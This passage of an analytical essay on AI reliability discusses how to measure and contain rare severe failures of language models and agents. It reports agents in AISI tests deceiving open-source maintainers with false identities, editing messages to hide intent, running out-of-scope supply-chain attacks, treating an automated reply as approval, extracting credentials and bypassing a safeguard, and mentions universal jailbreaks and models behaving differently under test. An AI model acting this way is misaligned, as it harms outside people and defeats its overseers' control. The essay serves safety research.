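where $h$ is the half-life on the tasks it can do. The 80% length is then $0.17h$ and the 50% length $0.85h$, a ratio of 0.20, which is close to the figure for Mythos Preview. To get the ratio for Opus 4.5, the agent would have to fail on about 16% of tasks regardless of length. These permanent failures could come from gaps in the agent's skills, or from faulty tasks that nobody could pass.

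An agent might never reach 99% reliability, however short its tasks are. The company using it would then have to find out which tasks it can't do, because giving it shorter ones wouldn't help. But if failure rates simply vary between kinds of task, the agent might be very reliable on the easy kinds.

METR's estimates can't settle which explanation is right, and they say little about 99% success. Its S-shaped curve implies that

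$$T_{99} = T_{50} \times \left(\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}\right)^{\ln 99 / \ln 4}$$

This gives about 4 minutes or less for Mythos Preview, compared with Ord's 14, and about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5, compared with about 4 minutes. Opus 4.5 may well do better on tasks of a few minutes than this estimate implies, because the tail of a fitted curve depends more on the shape the researcher chose than on the data. Direct evidence would require many short tasks with carefully checked scoring, since a benchmark with errors in 1% of its tasks can't distinguish 99% success from 99.9%.

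### Hostile inputs

The Princeton study excluded deliberate attacks, and METR's task lengths don't cover them either. Howe and colleagues studied them in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024). They found that size alone gave language models little or no added resistance, but that larger models responded substantially better to adversarial training. In a later version of the study, they also reported that attackers' success rose steadily with the computing power they used, and that attack was improving faster than defence for the models tested.

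Those models were small by today's standards, and recent commercial systems have become harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safety rules for many kinds of request. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but says AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested.

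Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that protection also varied widely between systems. Companies had deliberately worked on these safeguards, so the improvement isn't evidence that capability alone makes models resistant. The improvement fits better with Howe and colleagues' finding, since developers can make capable models harder to attack if they invest in doing so.

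A 40-fold increase in search time helps against casual attackers. It delays a determined attacker but doesn't limit the damage, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it and share it. Human search time also becomes a poor measure if attackers automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

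More recently, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI also found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning for signs of trouble, so this control can make a model harder for them to check even when its resistance to jailbreaks has improved.

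### Severe actions that nobody requested

The most worrying evidence comes from agents that took harmful actions on their own initiative. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute gave to seven models in July 2026. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

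In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

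The ten runs were far from evenly spread.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine in 43 is about 21%, but this shouldn't be treated as the model's general rate of misbehaviour. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks the mistake encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

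The other five models' clean record is weak evidence too. They had no incidents in 44 runs, but a true rate as high as about 6.6% would still be consistent with that result at the usual 5% significance level. The incident shows that capable agents can deceive strangers to complete a task nobody meant them to complete that way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

AISI then built a simulation to study similar behaviour without touching live systems, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

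Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is a good habit, but it doesn't protect anyone if the agent goes ahead without a real answer.

The rise from 0% to 29.2% contradicts the idea that severe failures fade as models improve. Part of it may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks. If two models attempted an attack equally often, the more skilful one would complete more of them. Skill can't be the whole explanation, since Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often. But Astra's advantage in skill over Sol is large. Sol never reached the goal in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company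 network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12.

Zero Energy is also an example of capability turning into reliable success very quickly, though at a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that no security team was there to respond. Whether the success came from skill or willingness makes no difference to the people whose software an agent attacks, but it matters to developers, because training an agent to respect limits won't necessarily make it less skilful, and an agent that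 rarely exceeds its authority can still do great damage when it does.

OpenAI's own tests give a more favourable picture of Astra. In a simulation based on internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket, a software-security company, gives the counts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. Those are rates of about 6.3 and 13.5 per 10,000 tasks, a difference too large to put down to chance if the flags were independent.

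The flagged actions were serious. In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read workplace messages. In another, it changed a script to get round a safeguard on a live system. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results are also uncertain because a model may have recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.

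The two results are compatible because OpenAI measured behaviour across a large sample of ordinary programming work, whereas AISI put the models in a situation chosen because earlier agents had gone wrong in a similar one. A model's average-case competence can improve in the first setting while its worst-case reliability gets worse in the second.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mix of situations. Let $q$ be the share of an agent's tasks that resemble AISI's simulation, and suppose for simplicity that a flag and a completed attack are equally bad. Astra then causes more severe events than Sol when

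$$q \times (0.292 - 0.063) > (1-q) \times (0.00135 - 0.00063)$$

which is true once $q$ exceeds about 0.3%, or one task in 320. If a completed attack is ten times as bad as a flagged action, the threshold falls to about one task in 3,200. Normal safeguards would push it up again, since OpenAI designed them to block such attacks and AISI had switched them off. Neither test provides an estimate of $q$, and AISI said after the July incident that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

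## Whether very rare failures can be measured before deployment

The tests described so far caught failures that happened at least a few times in 10,000 tasks. In the earlier comparison, the repaired version of system B needed a catastrophe rate of one in 100 million per decision to keep the risk over a million decisions to 1%. A developer who claims such a rate before release needs some way to measure it.

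### Counting clean trials

The most direct way is to run the system many times and check that it never fails. If the failure rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

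By this "rule of three", 3,000 clean trials support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. A claim of at most one in 100 million requires about 300 million clean trials. If the system fails once during those trials, the claim requires about 474 million trials in total, with no second failure.

Even a system that meets the claimed failure rate may not pass the test. If its true rate is one in a billion, a tenth of the claimed rate, it has only a 74% chance of completing 300 million trials without a failure.

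Computers can run the trials in parallel, but a person or a program must check each result. At a minute per check, 300 million checks would take 2,500 people a year. Strictly speaking, the developer would also have to repeat the trials whenever the model or the software around it changed.

Engineers of critical software ran into this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not show that software fails as rarely as aircraft require. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli also considered combining several separately written programs, but no experiment could confirm that such programs fail independently at rates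 this low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test implies about the future. Suppose that before the test, the developer considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

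When $m$ equals $n$, this probability is about one half. After a million clean trials, then, the chance that the next million will also be clean is only about 50%. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 99 million clean trials. A developer with other evidence, such as a simple design, can justify more confidence, but the extra confidence comes from that evidence and not from the test.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

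Evaluations of language models are usually far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites the anti-scheming study by Schoen and colleagues, in which one model misreported no grades in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the model's true misreporting rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write a program that compares two secret codes in the same amount of time whether or not they match. If the time varied, an attacker could use it to learn about the secret. The original and retrained models typically made no errors in 2,000 attempts each, which were too few to show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand attempts.

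### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that finds no failures doesn't distinguish a query that nearly caused one from a query that never could. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, recovers some of this information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the bad behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a large deployment.

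They convert each probability $p$ to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which spreads out very small probabilities. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

In a deployment of $n$ queries, the riskiest should be about a one-in-$n$ query. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving for the score gives

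$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

which converts back to a probability as $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest, a one-in-100 query, has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest has $10^{-4}$. Under the straight-line assumption, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%. For 100,000 queries it is about 1.7%, and for a million about 6.5%. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would learn that a large deployment will probably include a query that elicits one a few percent of the time.

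The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, those values approach one of three standard forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form. They justify this by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

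These figures hide some very large misses. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least

$$\frac{1.7 - 0.72 \times 1}{0.28} = 3.5$$

orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests helped. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

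Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it without sampling. Harmful answers with different wording didn't count. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would elicit a harmful answer in more than half of attempts. All the forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular chatbots answer billions of queries.

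### Training a model to fail predictably

The forecast is reliable only if the tail stays close to a straight line and the test contains the kinds of query that will be riskiest in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which the second condition fails. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million gets a chatbot to do something it should refuse. A developer who tests a million prompts has a 99% chance of seeing none of these, and would then be fitting the line only to other prompts. But about 100 of them will turn up once users have sent ten billion prompts.

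They also checked real prompts marked as toxic, taken from a collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the measured probability for the riskiest of 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others.

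This is worse than the original study's 34% rate of underestimates. In that study, a program generated all the queries from one set of instructions, so they were more likely to resemble one another than prompts from thousands of users would be.

A better forecasting formula can't help if common prompts carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the highest risks in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

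In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts therefore had an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a maze with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to do well in the maze reduced it by a factor of 15.

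A predictable model isn't necessarily safe. In one version of the password experiment without a safeguard against making the model riskier, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by blocking adjustments that would raise an input's risk score.

Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable. The score here covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters, the original version revealed the password in 388 and the retrained version in none. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of that size shows only that the remaining rate is probably below about one in 2,700.

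The training needs a deployment-sized set of inputs with known risk scores, so a developer must still make one large measurement first. The method then saves effort if the developer needs many forecasts for similar tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on the largest systems.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester samples from a second model, the proposal, which fails much more often, and corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe version of the model under test. For a query $c$, they estimate the chance of a harmful answer as

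$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are answers sampled from the proposal, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the tested model and the proposal give to each answer, and $h$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the proposal gives the same answer once in ten. Each appearance then counts as $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$ of a failure. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, the answer appears about 100 times, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, the correct rate. In 1,000 samples from the tested model itself, the answer would almost certainly never appear.

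Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Such estimates are useful because testing each request once misses most of the requests that can draw a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier once, 1.6% of them drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% drew at least one. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

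The correction works only if the proposal produces every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens otherwise. Suppose the tested model also fails in another way with probability $10^{-5}$, but the proposal produces that failure with probability only $10^{-6}$. If each test uses 1,000 samples, the failure doesn't appear in 999 out of 1,000 tests, and the estimate stays around $10^{-6}$, eleven times too low. In the remaining test, it appears once with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, roughly 900 times too high. The method is still correct on average, but no single test gives a useful estimate, and most make the model look safer than it is.

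Reichherzer and colleagues avoid some of these misses by extrapolating. They take a model from before and after safety training and combine the two so as to reverse the training's effect, by an amount $\alpha$ that they can turn up until failures are common. If $P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate at that setting and $s$ is the slope of its logarithm, the rate at another setting $\beta$ is approximately

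$$\ln P(\beta) \approx \ln P(\alpha) + (\beta - \alpha)\,s$$

In the secret codes example, the failure rate was measured at $\alpha = 4.5$, where 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The safety-trained model is at $\beta = -1$, 5.5 steps away, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of $e^{5.5 \times 0.2} \approx 3$.

In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The failure rates were as low as about one in 100,000, and each estimate required checking at most about 1,000 answers. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. Extrapolation avoided reweighting's worst errors on longer code that could fail in several ways.

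Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing severe failures can itself be dangerous. It is acceptable when the failure is a bad line of code that nobody runs, but not when an agent with live tools might carry it out. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no proposal model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample from the original model and use its internal activity to repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

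### Estimating a failure nobody has found

All the methods above need a failure or a query that nearly causes one. Wu and Hilton, who first studied low-probability estimation in language models, also wanted a method that works when nobody can find an example of the failure.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. The models had one, two or four layers, which is tiny by current standards, and the tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Those true values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, whereas each estimation method could use only 65,536.

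Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling on inputs, searching for text that produced the token. Another split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion combinations. The same approach works with dice. If a red die and a blue die are thrown together 12 times, each may show a six twice without a double six ever appearing. Pairing every red result with every blue one gives 144 combinations, four of which are double sixes, so the estimated probability of a double six is 4/144, or 1/36, which is correct.

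Importance sampling gave better estimates in their experiments, but it fails when an example of the rare output is hard to find. Their extreme case is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. The RSA-2048 trigger in Christiano's model is similarly hard to find. An estimator that used the model's internal structure might detect the danger without finding the trigger, though no existing method does this for a large model.

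Parulekar and Liu later returned to the same benchmark and found that the input-search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest. The two parts of the internal state are uncorrelated but not fully independent.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might be nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and generates new ones around them. This usually gave the most accurate estimates, but the recombination method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. The penalty that Wu and Hilton used shows the difference. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, it is

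$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry makes sense when deciding whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe, because releasing a dangerous system after an underestimate is worse than delaying a safe one after an overestimate.

A further step would be to calculate the probability from the network's structure, without running it on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for simple, wide networks that have not been trained. The calculation is much harder for trained language models, because it would have to account for the structure that training creates.

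### How low the methods have reached

The rates below are those that researchers checked against direct measurements. Several methods can output much smaller numbers, but nobody has confirmed them.

| Method | Rarest cases checked | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the riskiest queries | The riskiest of 90,000 queries | Commercial chatbots from 2024, mostly one fixed harmful sentence per topic |
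| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | About one in 10,000 | Small open-weight models, one question and one answer |
| Amplification by Reichherzer and colleagues | About one in 100,000 | Small open-weight models writing short code |
| Low-probability estimation by Wu and Hilton | One in a billion | Models of up to four layers choosing one token |

Only Wu and Hilton's benchmark covers rates below one in 100 million, and its outputs are single tokens that a developer could block. The methods for realistic answers don't reach rates below about one in 100,000. None of these experiments measured agents taking many actions with real tools, the setting in which the severe failures of 2026 occurred.

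The methods are already useful for more frequent failures. A developer can use them to compare two versions of a model or to check whether safety training reduced a rare error. They could also help settle whether severe failures become rarer as models improve, since researchers could track one failure's rate across several model generations instead of recording zero for each.

### Test queries and real queries

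Each estimate applies only to the queries the tester used. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the tested models. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one insulting request, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%, a factor of 300 million. The lower figure is far too small to check, but given the higher one, it would be a very misleading measure of the topic's risk.

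Testing many wordings is part of the remedy. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the rest fairly accurately. But they split one collection at random, so both groups had the same mixture of requests by design.

Real use changes after the test, which can make forecasts based on the test less accurate. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, which more than quadrupled the squared forecast error. They also prove that two sets of queries can be nearly identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risks, if the deployment is large enough. For example, a new kind of query that makes up one in a million queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but will appear about 1,000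 times in a deployment of a billion.

When this assumption fails, the case for treating worst-case reliability as a separate problem is stronger, because evaluators have to look for new kinds of input, collect examples and repeat the measurement even if the average score has improved.

### Failures without warning signs

Extrapolation works best when the chance of failure rises gradually as cases get harder. An agent that confuses similar folder names, for example, will probably err occasionally when the names differ by a few letters and more often when they differ by only one. Its error rate on the easier cases then helps predict its error rate on the hardest ones. Many failures of competence may follow this pattern, which would support the view that ordinary engineering can handle them.

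A failure with a specific trigger gives no such warning. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain date may be safe on every other date, so elicitation probabilities measured on those dates would not reveal the failure. People worried about bad motives have this case in mind, but a failure that appears without warning doesn't prove a bad motive. An unusual string of characters could get past a model's safeguards just as suddenly, and finding it would take the deliberate search that the separate-problem view recommends.

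### What the judge misses

Measuring very rare failures requires so many answers that another AI model usually judges which ones are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. Among a million answers, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and one real failure. The developer must then check every flagged answer by hand or accept an estimate that is about 1,000 times too high.

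A judge that misses a random fifth of failures lowers the estimated failure rate by a fifth, which hardly matters when other errors change it by a factor of ten. A judge that can't recognise a whole class of failure is a bigger problem, because importance sampling then gives a precise estimate that leaves that class out.

Reichherzer and colleagues avoided errors in judging failures in their running example by using a program that recognises unsafe comparisons in code. That works for harms with an exact definition. For other harms, people have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Reliability engineers do this kind of hazard analysis, which also supports the separate-problem view.

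More capable models should also be better judges, so this weakness gives some support to people who expect capability progress to help. But the judge may lose its advantage if the tested system is just as capable and is trying to hide the harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough misaligned system could behave harmfully without being detected. This kind of judge failure gives the most support to the motive-based view.

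### Behaviour that changes under test

All these estimates also assume that the system treats test queries like real ones. Some models don't, as described earlier, and better statistics can't correct for that. This failure supports the motive-based view most, because a system with something to hide has a reason to behave well when it detects a test. But a model that is merely more careful in tests would distort the estimates in the same way.

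Wu and Hilton suggest a way around the problem in principle. The tester would design a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives some probability, however small, to everything the system could meet in use. They could then use a method for estimating very low probabilities to check whether the system would ever cause a catastrophe on that distribution. The system couldn't rely on telling tests from real use, because the estimate would cover real inputs too.

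The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no system could meet it by accident. Otherwise, harmless accidents would dominate the estimate. The estimator would also have to distinguish extremely small probabilities from zero. If each of 100 tokens in a real input had a one-in-ten chance under the broad distribution, the whole input would have a probability of $10^{-100}$. The best results so far go no lower than one in a billion.

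## Whether the stakes can be lowered instead

If a developer can't show that a system causes a catastrophe less than once in 100 million decisions, they can instead arrange the system's surroundings so that no single error is catastrophic. For example, a company that keeps good backups doesn't have to prove that its agent will never delete the wrong file. On this view, a model of ordinary reliability may be good enough if people can keep its errors small and correct them quickly.

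### Harm per decision and latency

Christiano's bound on the total shortfall grows with $\rho$, the most that one decision can matter, and with the latency $k$, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it. Each of the common safeguards lowers one of these.

| Measure | Variable it lowers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | $\rho$ | Deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days |
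| Limited permissions | $\rho$ | The agent can't refund more than $100 |
| Human review | $\rho$ | A clerk approves each large payment |
| Staged release | $k$ | Only 1% of customers get the agent at first |
| Quick retraining | $k$ | The developer retrains the agent every hour instead of every night |

Reversibility matters more for agents than for chatbots. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains, a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent that sends a message or transfers money has already changed something. An early irreversible step can also prevent later corrections, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it. A company can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them, such as by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

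*IRIS* (2026) describes a program that studies how crystals change structure and calls a language model when a step of the calculation fails. The model can only pick a fix from a list that ordinary code has prepared, or stop. The code then checks the result again, and if no listed fix applies, the case goes to a person. The developers set these limits after a model wrote fluent but false statements about crystal symmetry, which the program's checks caught. The limits also prevent the model from applying a fix the programmers didn't anticipate, which is acceptable in a narrow calculation but would defeat the purpose of a general assistant.

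Human review lowers the expected harm of a decision. If a clerk stops 99 of every 100 harmful payments, each harmful payment the system proposes does a hundredth of the harm on average. But $\rho$ covers the worst output the system could produce, so it stays high if there is even one disastrous action that the clerk would always approve.

Staged release and quick retraining reduce latency only if somebody notices the fault. If developers take ten days to discover a fault and one day to retrain the agent, cutting the retraining time to an hour shortens the total from 11 days to about ten. Suspending the agent as soon as they discover the fault would have nearly the same effect, since a suspended agent makes no further decisions.

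Better average performance can raise the stakes that these measures are supposed to lower. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small agents that tend to repeat an action they have just seen fail. Correcting this habit saves time, but an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that is stuck. According to the paper, agents therefore still need a step limit and confirmation before any action with side effects.

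Developers can also ask the model itself to be careful. A specification in *SIGMA* (2026) tells a model to accept a worse expected outcome for less variance when harm might be irreversible. This helps only as far as the model follows the instruction, unlike a limit that separate software enforces.

### Checks that miss the same failures

Suppose a monitoring program and a human reviewer each miss one harmful action in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same action is

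$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that, as with the redundant systems discussed earlier, a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause. Both might rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do, for example. The chance that both miss is then

$$10^{-4} + \left(9 \times 10^{-4}\right)^2 \approx 10^{-4}$$

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high.

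A third check with the same weakness would leave the figure at about one in 10,000. Cutting the share of misses common to both checks from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about one in 91,000. The developer therefore gains more from making the two checks different than from adding another of the same kind.

Imperfect layers can still make catastrophes very rare. If an agent attempts a catastrophic action once in 10,000 decisions and the two checks together miss one attempt in 10,000, catastrophes occur once in 100 million decisions. That is the rate required of the repaired system B, but here the developer can test the parts separately, which is much easier. To test the checks, the developer can plant harmful actions and count how many get past both. By the rule of three, 30,000 planted actions with no misses support a claim of at most one miss in 10,000, whereas testing the whole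 system directly would take 300 million trials without a catastrophe.

But the planted actions have to resemble the real ones. If an agent wants to get past the checks, it will look for actions they miss, so a miss rate measured on ordinary errors will be far too low. Layers of checks therefore protect better against mistakes than against bad motives.

### Whether alignment methods fail together

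The same question arises for the methods developers use to align a model. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) begin with two extreme cases for ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1, where safety needs only one of them to work. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

To see which extreme is closer, Dung and Mai judged seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that becomes deceptive early in training. Three of the methods fit easily into current practice: rewarding answers that human raters prefer, using ratings from another AI model instead, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. Every condition that threatens the method based on human ratings also threatens the other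 two, so using all three adds little protection against those conditions.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Representation engineering finds a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty and alters them. In Dung and Mai's table, the two methods share only one weakness, which is that a model may generalise dangerously from its alignment training. Six of the seven methods have this weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be less capable for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason to use something else.

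These are two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. They count a condition against a method if it has any non-negligible chance of defeating the method, so their table doesn't distinguish slight weaknesses from fatal ones. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, the table lists no weakness to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that the method may be prone to both.

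Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other safeguards that operate after training, though they consider these safeguards promising, partly because they work so differently from training methods. Their analysis is a reason not to rely on several similar training methods. It gives only indirect support to external limits, since Dung and Mai never tested whether such limits fail independently of training.

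### The theory of asking for help

An agent can also lower the stakes by handing unfamiliar decisions to a person. Plaut and colleagues developed a theory of when this works. The agent's payoff $\mu_t$ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, and its overall score is the product described earlier:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Multiplying the chances is valid even if the dangers at different steps are related, because each chance is conditional on the agent having survived so far.

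Adding up the payoffs from each step would let good steps make up for a fatal one. For example, one agent might have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 100 steps, while another is perfectly safe on 99 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe on the other. If the payoff for a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, both agents total 99. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all 100 steps, which is about 37% for the first agent and zero for the second.

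The agent never observes these payoffs, because people in real life see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it what they would do. It also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers elsewhere, so Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's choice in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

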